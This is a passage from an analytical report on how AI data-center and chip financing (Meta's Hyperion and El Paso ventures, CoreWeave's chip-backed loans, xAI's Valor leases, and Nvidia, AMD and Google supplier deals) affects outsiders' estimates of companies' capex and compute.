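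S&P adds nothing for the guarantee. An outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed sum, so S&P expects Meta could leave without paying. S&P said it would keep monitoring the gap between the two amounts and could change its view, whatever the accounting treatment.

Moody's two scenarios leave out the outcome S&P identified, in which Meta leaves and the campus keeps its value. But a 2025 appraisal is weak evidence about that outcome, because Meta is most likely to give up a campus of this size if demand for AI computing has fallen, and other tenants would then probably pay less for it too. S&P's argument also doesn't rebut Moody's point about renewals, since Meta will probably want to keep a valuable campus.

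The disagreement affects Meta's credit assessment but not its accounts, so it has no effect on capex. The renewal options matter more to an outsider estimating compute, because they make a large campus look small in the lease footnote. Anyone who assumed that Hyperion's $12.31 billion covered 17 years, the average for Oracle's unstarted leases, would estimate the annual rent at about $720 million and the campus at less than a quarter of its real size.

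### El Paso and the expansion of Hyperion

Meta used nearly the same structure again in July 2026, for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that funds managed by BlackRock would own 80 percent of the venture. Meta will be the only tenant at first.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owners | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% |
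| Development cost, without servers | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Stated power | 2.064 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Four years, renewable up to 20 |
| Initial guarantee | About $28 billion | About $13 billion |
| Expected start | Leases begin in 2029 | Capacity starts to come online in 2028 |

Hyperion's power figure comes from S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The two campuses cost about the same per gigawatt, at $13 billion and $14 billion. Outsiders can use these figures to roughly convert the cost of a similar venture into power, although they come from only two campuses, both built by Meta.

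At El Paso, too, a headline can easily attribute to the tenant spending that its partner will do. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) reported that Meta would spend more than $10 billion to develop the campus. Meta's July announcement repeated the $10 billion figure, although Meta's 20 percent share of the development cost is about $2.8 billion. Servers might account for the rest, but Meta did not say so. Adding Meta's $10 billion to the venture's $14 billion would probably count some buildings twice.

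Outsiders had a hint that a deal was coming. At the end of March, Meta classified $1.48 billion of data-center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, as held for sale. It said it planned to contribute them to a third party, with which it would develop data centers. Meta did not name the site, but four months later it agreed to contribute land and construction worth about $2.3 billion to the El Paso venture. It had also classified Hyperion's assets as held for sale before transferring them to Blue Owl's venture.

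In July 2026 Meta raised its planned investment in Hyperion to $50 billion and the campus's planned power to 5 gigawatts (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). The 2025 venture covers about 2 gigawatts. Meta's capex will include the cost of the remaining buildings if Meta owns them directly, but will exclude most of it if Meta sets up another vehicle. The cost of a single campus could therefore be partly in Meta's capex and partly outside it.

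Meta still announces some campuses as its own spending, including a 1-gigawatt site in Lebanon, Indiana. The site was expected to open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). The El Paso campus was also presented as Meta's own spending until July, so outsiders can't tell from such an announcement who will own the buildings when they open.

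### What leaves Meta's capex and what stays

According to Meta's announcements, both ventures cover the buildings and the long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. The announcements don't mention servers or chips. Tenants generally buy those themselves, so Meta will probably pay for Hyperion's servers and report the cost in its capex as usual, unless it rents the chips from another vehicle.

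Most of the $27 billion for the buildings will not enter Meta's capex. Because Meta classifies the leases as operating leases, the buildings won't enter its capex when the leases begin either. Meta records even its own 20 percent share as an investment in another company rather than as property.

The servers will probably cost more than everything the venture builds. If equipment makes up 65 percent of the total cost of a campus, as Microsoft's accounts suggest, Hyperion's equipment would cost about $50 billion. That share could be higher at a campus full of AI chips.

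The two ventures have a fairly small effect on estimates of Meta's chip purchases. Excluding work Meta had already done, about $22 billion of construction remained at Hyperion and $12 billion at El Paso. Spread over the years until the campuses open, that is very roughly $11 billion a year while both are under construction. Meta forecast capex of $130–145 billion for 2026, so including the ventures would raise annual capex at that level by about 8 percent.

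An outsider who assumed that Meta still spent the same share of its capex on chips would therefore underestimate its chip purchases by about 7 percent. Uncertainty about that share matters much more, because assuming 40 percent instead of 30 raises the estimate by a third.

The error would grow if Meta moved more campuses into vehicles, up to 35 percent if it owned no buildings, like the tenant in the earlier example. It would also change from year to year, because Meta's capex excludes the construction spending now but will include the servers around 2028 and 2029. Capex could then jump even if Meta were expanding at the same rate.

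### What the deals reveal about compute

The ventures also make public information that companies rarely publish about campuses they own. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a guide to the deal's documents, counted roughly a dozen US AI campuses of at least 1 gigawatt under construction in May 2026. It found that only Hyperion had a full published credit opinion, bonds on the market and visible terms for the tenant.

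Hyperion's rent is about $1.5 million a year per megawatt of stated power. If the stated 2.064 gigawatts covers the whole facility and is 20 to 50 percent more than its IT power, the rent is about $1.8–2.2 million a year per megawatt of IT power. This helps check the $1.5–2 million assumed earlier for Oracle's leases, though Oracle's landlords may provide different equipment.

The stated power also gives a rough idea of how much compute the campus could hold. Hyperion's first 2 gigawatts would hold between 1.2 million and 1.8 million H100-equivalents at 865 per megawatt, Epoch AI's ratio for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025. The lower figure applies if the stated power includes a large allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the higher one if it is all IT power. Either would exceed the 1 million that Epoch estimated for Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025. Newer chips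 could raise the total considerably by 2029.

Outsiders who follow the deals therefore lose little information about how much compute Hyperion could hold, but those who look only at capex miss most of the cost of its buildings. As with any lease, neither group can tell how much of its compute will go to Meta's AI lab rather than to advertising and social media.

Smaller vehicles may be harder to trace. Besides the Hyperion venture, Meta had variable interest entities in March 2026 that it did not consolidate, and it could lose at most $5.79 billion on them. It gave only that total, without naming the entities or saying whether any owned data centers.

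## Loans secured on chips, and chips rented from vehicles

The ventures that own Hyperion and El Paso pay for buildings, and Meta will probably buy the servers itself. Other deals finance the chips. A neocloud can borrow against its chips and repay the loan from its customers' rent. The chips then stay in the neocloud's own accounts. Alternatively, an outside vehicle can own the chips and rent them to a developer, and the chips may then never enter the developer's capex.

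### How a chip-backed loan works

The neocloud signs a contract to rent computing to a customer for several years. It then sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and hold the contract. The subsidiary borrows money to buy the chips, collects the rent, and uses it to cover running costs and repay the lenders. Whatever is left goes to the neocloud.

The lenders' risk depends largely on three terms:

- The advance rate is the loan as a share of what the equipment costs. At 80 percent, the lenders put up $80 of every $100 and the neocloud finds the other $20.
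- The repayment schedule sets how quickly the borrower pays back the principal. Chips lose value fast, so lenders want the debt to shrink fast too.
- Recourse is the lenders' right to claim money from the parent if the subsidiary can't pay. Without it, they can take only what the subsidiary owns.

CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the main terms of a $3.1 billion loan that it agreed in May 2026.

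| Term | CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan |
|---|---|
| Borrower | A subsidiary set up for the loan |
| Purpose | Mainly AI servers and related infrastructure for particular customer contracts |
| Drawing period | CoreWeave can borrow in stages until September 2026 |
| Final repayment | November 2031 |
| Interest | SOFR, a benchmark interest rate, plus 4.5 percentage points |
| Security | Nearly all the subsidiary's assets, and ownership of the subsidiary itself |
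| Recourse | CoreWeave guarantees the whole loan |
| Coverage test | Cash available for debt payments must be at least 1.35 times the payments due |

If the subsidiary borrowed the full amount at 8.2 percent, assuming a SOFR of 3.7 percent, and repaid it in equal monthly instalments over five years, it would pay the lenders about $760 million a year. To pass the coverage test, it would need at least $1.02 billion a year in rent from customers after running costs.

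If there are serious problems with a customer contract, the lenders may be able to declare a default. They could then take over the subsidiary, with its chips and any remaining contracts. That might change who uses the chips, but it would not change how many exist.

CoreWeave controls the subsidiary, so its consolidated accounts include the subsidiary's chips and debt, and its capex includes the chip purchases. An outsider who added the $3.1 billion loan to CoreWeave's capex would count the same chips twice. The customers' accounts show only an expense for cloud services, unless their contracts count as leases.

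CoreWeave closed at least three chip-backed loans in 2026, for $8.5 billion, $3.1 billion and $2.6 billion, which together allow it to borrow $14.2 billion. That total is a minimum for new chip-backed lending in 2026, because it covers only one company.

### Estimating chips from the size of a loan

A loan gives outsiders another way to estimate how many chips a company is buying:

chips = amount borrowed ÷ advance rate ÷ equipment cost per chip

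The cost per chip has to include a share of the servers, networking and anything else the loan pays for. Epoch AI cites a report that Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each. A range of $35,000 to $50,000 allows for different chips and more equipment around them.

CoreWeave's summary of the $3.1 billion loan gives no advance rate. If it was between 70 and 90 percent, the loan would pay for roughly this many chips:

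| Advance rate | Total equipment cost | Chips at $50,000 each | Chips at $35,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $3.4 billion | 69,000 | 98,000 |
| 80% | $3.9 billion | 78,000 | 111,000 |
| 70% | $4.4 billion | 89,000 | 127,000 |

The highest estimate is 84 percent above the lowest, even though the size of the loan is known exactly. The true number could be below the lowest estimate if CoreWeave doesn't borrow the full amount. Converting chips into H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty, because the calculation doesn't show which generation of chip CoreWeave is buying.

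Loans are more useful for showing when equipment will arrive and who will use it. The drawing period suggests that CoreWeave expected to pay for most of this equipment by September 2026. CoreWeave named OpenAI as a customer that an earlier loan, of $2.6 billion in July 2025, would help it serve. On the same assumptions, that loan would pay for 58,000 to 106,000 chips, which OpenAI's own spending on data centers would not include.

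Outsiders should be wary of applying one advance rate to every loan, because lenders treat borrowers' customers differently. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 got an A3 rating from Moody's and was the first investment-grade loan secured on such equipment and a customer contract, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). Two months later, Moody's rated the $3.1 billion loan Ba2, five notches lower. CoreWeave said that loan depends on two customer contracts. CoreWeave was borrowing to buy similar equipment both times, so the customers' ability to pay probably explains much of the gap. Lenders may well advance more per chip when the customer is more creditworthy, in which case a dollar of the March loan represents fewer chips than a dollar of the later one.

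### Chip life and resale value

Lenders don't need the chips to have any resale value if a customer has agreed to pay enough rent to clear the whole debt. They only need the chips to keep working and the customer to keep paying. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type relied on customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due.

CoreWeave announced that its other $2.6 billion loan, from 2026, covers shorter contracts. Lenders in such deals have to judge what used chips will be worth when a contract ends.

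Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the equipment, and a lender advances 80 percent, or $32,000. The loan runs for five years at 8.2 percent, with equal monthly payments, but the customer's contract lasts only three years. When the contract ends, the borrower still owes about $14,400, or 36 percent of the original cost. To repay that on schedule, the chip has to earn about $0.89 an hour, after running costs, for two more years.

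A lender that expects chips to lose value evenly over six years would value this one at $20,000 after three years, more than enough to cover the debt. If the chip lost its value evenly over four years instead, it would be worth $10,000 at that point. To keep the debt below that amount, the lender would have to cut the advance rate to about 56 percent.

The assumed life of the chips therefore affects how many chips an outsider should infer from a loan. At an advance rate of 56 percent, a loan of a given size corresponds to about 44 percent more chips than at 80 percent, because the borrower puts in more of its own money. Estimates based on loan size can thus understate a company's chip purchases when lenders are cautious.

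Interest rates are limited evidence of what older chips are worth. In 2025 CoreWeave renegotiated an older loan and got a rate "significantly below the original cost", but the new rate applied to money it had not yet borrowed, so the lenders were mostly judging future purchases.

SpaceX's refinancing of debt at xAI, the AI developer it bought in February 2026, is even weaker evidence of how lenders judge chips. xAI had borrowed about $5 billion in 2025, most of it at 12.5 percent. SpaceX repaid that debt in March 2026 with part of an unsecured $20 billion bank loan at 4.58 percent. The bank loan's shorter term explains some of the difference in rates, but the main reason is that a much stronger company was promising to repay.

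### The chips xAI rents from Valor

xAI runs two large sites, Colossus and Colossus 2. In October 2025 it agreed to rent chips from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Two more leases followed in January and April 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reported. The three leases require payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion, or about $20.2 billion in total, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document it filed for its share offering. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments.

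SpaceX's filing shows that the debt from the first two leases is on its balance sheet, and came to $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026. When the first deal was new, it looked like a way to keep chips and debt out of xAI's accounts. A Bloomberg Law headline that month, *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025), described both companies' debt as off-balance-sheet.

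The first two deals were sale-leasebacks, in which a company sells an asset to an investor and immediately rents it back. Under US accounting rules, the sale doesn't count if the rental is a finance lease, so the company has to keep the asset on its books and treat the sale price as a loan. Accountants call this a failed sale-leaseback, although nothing has gone wrong with the deal itself.

Roytburg suggests that the auditor, PwC, rejected a structure that would have kept the financing off the balance sheet. SpaceX's explanation is that the leases would have been finance leases. The dispute matters for judging the company's intentions, but the chips and debt are in its accounts either way.

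The Valor deals appear in SpaceX's footnote on debt, so an outsider who read only the lease footnote would miss them. SpaceX's ordinary leases had $5.8 billion of minimum payments left at the end of March, far less than the total owed to Valor.

### How much equipment the leases cover

The $20.2 billion includes interest, so it overstates the cost of the equipment. SpaceX's accounts can be used in two ways to estimate how much Valor paid under the first lease.

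One estimate starts from the $4.51 billion that SpaceX owed Valor at the end of 2025. SpaceX had already paid $885 million, of which it recorded $66 million as interest. Adding the remaining $819 million back to the debt gives about $5.3 billion. The other estimate starts from the $16.06 billion that SpaceX and its subsidiaries raised from debt and similar financing in 2025. Subtracting the $10.97 billion in loans and bonds from other lenders leaves about $5.1 billion.

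The two estimates are close, and their midpoint of $5.2 billion is about 74 percent of the first lease's total payments. If interest makes up the same share of the other two leases, all three cover about $15 billion of equipment. At $35,000 to $50,000 per chip, that is 300,000 to 430,000 chips. Treating the full $20.2 billion in payments as the cost of equipment would give 400,000 to 580,000.

The lower range is plausible for Colossus 2, where SpaceX had installed 220,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and planned to add at least 220,000 more. But SpaceX's summary of the leases describes the assets only as "computing and related equipment", and some of that equipment could be at the first Colossus site. The leases probably finance many of the chips already in the chip counts, so adding the two together would count those chips twice.

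The repayment dates in the filing also suggest that the leases last roughly five years. Repayments on SpaceX's debt, excluding the $20 billion bank loan, run until 2030, and 99 percent of that debt at the end of March came from the first two Valor deals.

At the end of 2028, when the chips will have been in use for about three years, SpaceX will still owe roughly 48 percent of what Valor paid for them. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they will then be worth about half their original cost, barely enough to cover the debt. If they lose it over four years, they will be worth only a quarter, so Valor is relying heavily on SpaceX's guarantee.

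### What happens to capex

Because the first transaction didn't count as a sale, SpaceX still records the chips as its property and the cash it spent on them as capex. It records the money from Valor separately, as financing. SpaceX's AI capex was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Adding the Valor leases to these figures would count the same chips twice.

If Valor had bought the first batch directly from the supplier and rented it to xAI on an operating lease, AI capex for 2025 would have been about $7.5 billion instead of $12.7 billion. This assumes xAI had paid for those chips by the end of the year. An outsider who assumed the usual share went on chips would then have underestimated xAI's purchases by 41 percent, compared with an error of about 7 percent from Meta's two building ventures.

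Unpaid bills also distort SpaceX's capex. At the end of 2025, the company had received $7.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Its capex counts only cash payments, so it excluded this $4.6 billion increase. The increase covers the whole company, including rockets and satellites, but it is almost as large as the first Valor deal. Some of the jump in capex in early 2026 probably paid for equipment that had arrived months earlier.

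Epoch AI avoids all of these problems for xAI by estimating its chips from the capacity of its data centers, whoever owns the equipment.

### Why chips are harder to move off the books than buildings

Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so even a short lease can count as a finance lease. The usual threshold is 75 percent of the asset's remaining useful life, which is four and a half years for new chips that last six years and three years for those that last four.

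A lease also counts as a finance lease if it lets the owner recover nearly all its money from one tenant. To keep the chips out of the tenant's accounts, the owner generally has to accept a real risk that nobody will want them later. Few lenders will take that risk without a high rent, so the chips that companies can most easily move off their books are also expensive to finance.

Power equipment is easier to move. xAI owns 49.9 percent of a venture called Stateline, which will rent power-generation equipment to one of its data-center campuses. SpaceX doesn't consolidate the venture, partly because its partner, Solaris, runs the equipment and will decide where it goes after the first rental term. Control over the assets' later use also helped keep Hyperion out of its tenant's accounts. At the end of 2025, the Stateline rental was among $1.6 billion of signed operating leases that had not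 started.

Headline capex can leave out even chips on a finance lease if the company rented them from the start and, like Alphabet and Oracle, counts only cash purchases.

| Arrangement | Whose capex includes the chips | What the public can see | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave borrows through its own subsidiary | CoreWeave's | Chips and debt in CoreWeave's accounts | Adding the loan to capex |
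| xAI sells chips to Valor and rents them back, and the sale doesn't count | SpaceX's | Chips and debt in SpaceX's accounts | Adding the lease payments to capex |
| A private vehicle buys chips and rents them out on an operating lease | The vehicle's, which it may not publish | A lease asset and liability, if the tenant publishes accounts | Missing the chips |

Sean (2026) wrote in November, in *Sale-Leaseback, Explained*, that Amazon had discussed selling about $8 billion of Nvidia chips and renting them back. If the deal qualified as a sale under accounting rules, the chips would leave Amazon's balance sheet, but Amazon's past capex would still include the original purchase. An outsider who added the buyer's spending to Amazon's capex would count the chips twice.

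Chip rentals are hardest to detect when neither the vehicle nor the developer publishes accounts. That was true of Valor and xAI in October 2025, and SpaceX's share-offering documents disclosed the figures only the following May. Epoch AI's world total would still include the chips, but Epoch puts chips it can't assign to a particular company in a category called "Other". A private vehicle's chips could therefore be counted there even though a developer listed elsewhere in the dataset was using them.

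## Suppliers that fund their own customers

Some of the money for AI chips comes from the companies that sell them. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia has made the largest deals of this kind, but other suppliers make them too. Google, Amazon and Broadcom all help finance Anthropic while supplying it with compute or equipment, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

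Circular deals take several forms:

- The supplier buys shares in the customer.
- The supplier gives the customer some of its own shares.
- The supplier lends the customer money, or lets it pay later.
- The supplier gives a lease guarantee, a promise to pay the customer's rent if the customer cannot.
- The supplier rents back computing time on chips it has sold.

Supplier financing can lead people estimating compute to overstate or understate a customer's chip purchases, depending on the form of the deal.

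### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The companies expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

The letter of intent was not a binding contract, and Nvidia's next quarterly report warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI, as Wccftech reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest a smaller sum, $30 billion, in a funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that an investment of $100 billion was probably no longer possible.

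The amount Nvidia has paid is harder to determine. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $25 billion in outstanding commitments to buy shares, across all companies, as of July 26, 2026. If that total includes everything Nvidia still owed OpenAI, Nvidia had paid at least $5 billion of the $30 billion by then.

The gigawatt figure was the more misleading part of the original announcement. At 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 10 gigawatts of IT power would support about 8.7 million, five times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the letter only set a target, and most of the capacity depended on data centers that did not yet exist.

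Outsiders can also count the money from such an investment twice. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $40 billion and buys $50 billion of equipment. The neocloud announces $10 billion of funding and later reports $50 billion of capex. Adding the two gives $60 billion, which is 20 percent too high.

Estimating chip purchases from the investment alone causes a much bigger error in the other direction. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about Nvidia's support for neoclouds, explains that Nvidia's equity covers the part of a purchase that lenders won't finance. In the article's example, $10 billion from Nvidia makes $50 billion of purchases possible, so an estimate based only on the investment would miss four-fifths of the chips.

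The risk of counting money twice is greater when a developer rents its compute. OpenAI might raise $10 billion from Nvidia and spend it on cloud services from Oracle, which buys Nvidia chips to provide them. The same money could then appear as OpenAI's funding, OpenAI's cloud bill, Oracle's capex and Nvidia's revenue. Estimating the number of chips from Nvidia's revenue avoids double counting, because Nvidia books each sale only once.

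### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of AI chips over several years. Instead of cash, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each.

OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets. The last stage requires a share price of $600, compared with about $165 just before the announcement. AMD planned to start delivering the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI can have earned only a small part of them by late that year.

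If OpenAI earned all the AMD shares available to it and they were worth $600 each, its stake would be worth $96 billion. It could sell shares to buy more AMD chips, and an outsider could then count the same money twice, as new funding and as spending on chips.

The warrants also affect AMD's revenue. US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the supplier deducts their value from the revenue it records on its sales to that customer. Anyone who divides the reduced revenue by the full price of a chip will count too few chips:

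underestimate = value of the shares ÷ sales before the discount

The rules fix the value of the shares when the supplier grants them, so a later rise in AMD's share price doesn't increase the deduction. At $165 each, 160 million shares were worth about $26 billion, which is an upper limit because OpenAI may never earn some of them. If OpenAI paid $100 billion for the full 6 gigawatts, a deduction of $26 billion would make an estimate of how many chips it bought 26 percent too low, and a deduction of $10 billion would make it 10 percent too low.

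Outsiders can avoid this error by using the price after the discount, but AMD's customers seldom reveal what they pay and disclose little about how many chips each of them buys. Epoch AI relies mainly on estimates from 2024, which attribute most of AMD's AI chip sales to Meta and Microsoft. Those shares will become a worse guide as deliveries to OpenAI grow.

### Loans and late payment

A supplier can lend a customer the money for its chips. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering $350 billion of chip financing for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, as well as a guarantee on the campus itself. The list of commitments Nvidia published in August included the guarantee but no such loan.

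Nvidia has also tried to raise money for AI infrastructure from other lenders, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia taps Wall Street for a half-trillion dollars* (2026) reported. Outsiders can infer little about how many chips exist from a fundraising target, since the borrowers still have to agree on loans, draw the money and receive the equipment.

Suppliers also provide a more ordinary form of credit by letting customers pay later, and this is already affecting Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's customers owed it the equivalent of 60 days of sales at the end of July 2026, up from 45 days three months earlier. Nvidia attributed the rise to longer payment terms on large agreements with some customers with investment-grade credit ratings. At that quarter's rate of sales, the additional 15 days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit, equal to 18 percent of the quarter's data-center revenue.

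Companies such as Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments as capex, so longer payment terms delay when the chips show up in their capex, as with SpaceX's unpaid bills. Their capex can therefore appear to slow while deliveries are still rising.

### Google's lease guarantees

Several bitcoin-mining companies have moved into AI data centers because they already control sites with large power connections. They need to borrow heavily to build, and lenders may doubt that a young AI company can pay rent as a tenant for 10 or 20 years. Google has agreed to cover the rent if the tenant defaults, which makes it easier for the miners to borrow.

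Morgan Stanley counted about $17 billion of these guarantees from Google, as 赵 reported in *AI资本局*. They cover more than 1,000 megawatts at four projects run by Cipher, Hut 8, TeraWulf and Flash Compute. Each guarantee typically matches the project's construction debt, takes effect when the lease begins and shrinks over time. Google doesn't record a liability unless a payment becomes probable, the same threshold that keeps Meta's Hyperion guarantee off its balance sheet.

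Alphabet's potential payments under its guarantees if data-center tenants default rose from $6.5 billion at the end of September 2025 to $43.8 billion in its mid-2026 accounts, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026). If the ratio of dollars to megawatts in Morgan Stanley's count holds for the whole amount, the guarantees support about 2.6 gigawatts. This estimate is rough because a guarantee can cover all of a tenant's rent or only part of it.

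None of this $43.8 billion is spending by Google, so an outsider who added it to Google's capex and also counted the landlords' construction spending would count the same buildings twice.

A guarantee can still reveal where capacity will open and which chips it will hold. In November 2026 Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent at three buildings that TeraWulf is preparing in Hawesville, Kentucky. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, gives the main terms:

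| Term | Hawesville |
|---|---|
| Tenant | Anthropic |
| Computing capacity | About 401 megawatts |
| Lease | 20 years, worth roughly $19 billion in total |
| Rent begins | In stages from late 2027 to the second quarter of 2028 |
| Limit on Google's exit | For the first six years of coverage, Google can't withdraw while its TPUs can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment |

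The limit on Google's exit suggests that the parties expect to fill much of the site with TPUs. Google's promise to support the rent is firmest while the buildings use chips it designed, which shows what it gets in return. The site would hold about 350,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch's ratio for Anthropic at the end of 2025, though newer chips could raise that number. The site adds nothing to Anthropic's compute in 2026.

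The rent is about $2.4 million a year per megawatt, slightly above the $1.8–2.2 million estimated for Hyperion. This makes the megawatt figure plausible. A much lower rent per megawatt would suggest that the figure included power for cooling or later expansion.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia has given a much larger guarantee for PORTS-Pike, a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI will rent the data centers for 20 years. In return for the guarantee, it promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

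The July reports described a guarantee of $250 billion for a 10-gigawatt campus. By August 21 the figure was below $120 billion, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. Nvidia finally agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for about 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more.

Nvidia committed to a smaller first stage, but its guarantee per gigawatt barely changed, falling from $25 billion to $24.7 billion. If it later uses the whole option on similar terms, the guarantee would reach about $200 billion for 8 gigawatts.

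The $105 billion takes effect in phases, as data centers become ready for service and meet other conditions. Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, 2026, although their combined maximum had reached $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

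NVIDIA's guarantee, capped at $105 billion, also has little to do with the cost of chips. It covers data-center, power and transmission infrastructure, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. That helps explain why it is so large compared with the development cost of Meta's campuses, about $13–14 billion per gigawatt. An outsider who divided $105 billion by $37,500 per chip would get 2.8 million chips, but the guarantee does not represent chip orders.

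Nvidia separately estimates that each generation of hardware at the campus will include about 1.5 million of its chips and bring in $150–200 billion of revenue, or $100,000 to $133,000 per chip including the surrounding systems. Dividing the same revenue by $37,500 per chip would give 4 to 5.3 million chips. Using one generation's price to count another's chips can therefore badly distort the estimate, partly because a later chip may combine more processors in one package.

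As with CoreWeave's chip-backed loans, a default could change who uses the chips but not how many exist. Nvidia's smaller guarantees for neoclouds allow it to take over the lease and either use the space itself or rent it to someone else.

### Nvidia's rental commitments

Nvidia also rents back chips it has sold. Morgan Stanley counted $27 billion of Nvidia's commitments to pay for cloud services, and by July 2026 the figure had risen to $29 billion. Nvidia uses this capacity to design chips and develop its own AI models and self-driving software.

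The cloud company still owns these chips, but Nvidia uses them. An outsider who assumed that the cloud company's whole fleet served frontier developers would therefore overestimate those developers' compute.

The amounts are large enough to affect compute estimates. Nvidia expects to pay $8 billion under these agreements in its 2028 fiscal year, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028. At the $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour that Epoch used for Anthropic at the end of 2024, that would rent about 470,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Epoch's estimate for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 was 640,000. At lower rental prices, the $8 billion would rent more.

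Nvidia separately lists another $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements," which work differently. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, which reassures the banks. In exchange, it receives a share of the neocloud's rental revenue above that level (Fortune, 2026).

An earlier agreement with CoreWeave shows why such a commitment is a poor measure of Nvidia's own use. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy capacity CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, up to an initial value of $6.3 billion. If CoreWeave finds enough customers, Nvidia uses none of that capacity.

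| Nvidia's commitment at July 26, 2026 | Amount | Likely user of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service agreements | $29 billion | Nvidia |
| Leases for its own data centers, not yet started | $25 billion | Nvidia |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 billion | Mostly the neoclouds' customers, if demand is strong |
| Leases it expects to reassign, not yet started | $20 billion | Other companies |

The four rows add up to $110 billion, but only $54 billion of that is for capacity Nvidia plans to use itself. The total also combines cloud agreements, which cover working chips, with leases, which may cover only a building.

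The AI cloud agreements may also influence who gets the chips. *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* (Tom's Hardware) covered a report that Nvidia had told cloud providers to rent these chips only to customers it approved. The report also said Nvidia had paused the initiative, which Nvidia denied. If the approval rule exists, an outsider trying to identify the users would need to know Nvidia's preferences as well as the neocloud's contracts.

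### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics argue that Nvidia is creating some of its own demand. A customer that could not otherwise afford the chips buys them with Nvidia's help, Nvidia reports higher sales, and those sales encourage investors to invest more in similar customers. The process can reverse if investors lose confidence. In October 2026, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell 15 to 20 percent in a week, according to Parekh.

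The usual precedent is the telecom boom around 2000, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone and internet companies money to buy equipment from them. By late 2000, Lucent had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many of those customers then failed, leaving the equipment makers with bad loans and far fewer orders.

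The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counted $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion in direct investments. Together these equal about 45 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its July-quarter pace. The article likened Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand its market.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of three items in Nvidia's accounts: $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of AI cloud agreements and $20 billion of leases it expects to reassign. The Ohio guarantee alone makes up almost two-thirds of the total, and it will not begin before 2028. It therefore did not pay for chips that Nvidia delivered in 2026, although the prospect of it may have helped OpenAI raise money.

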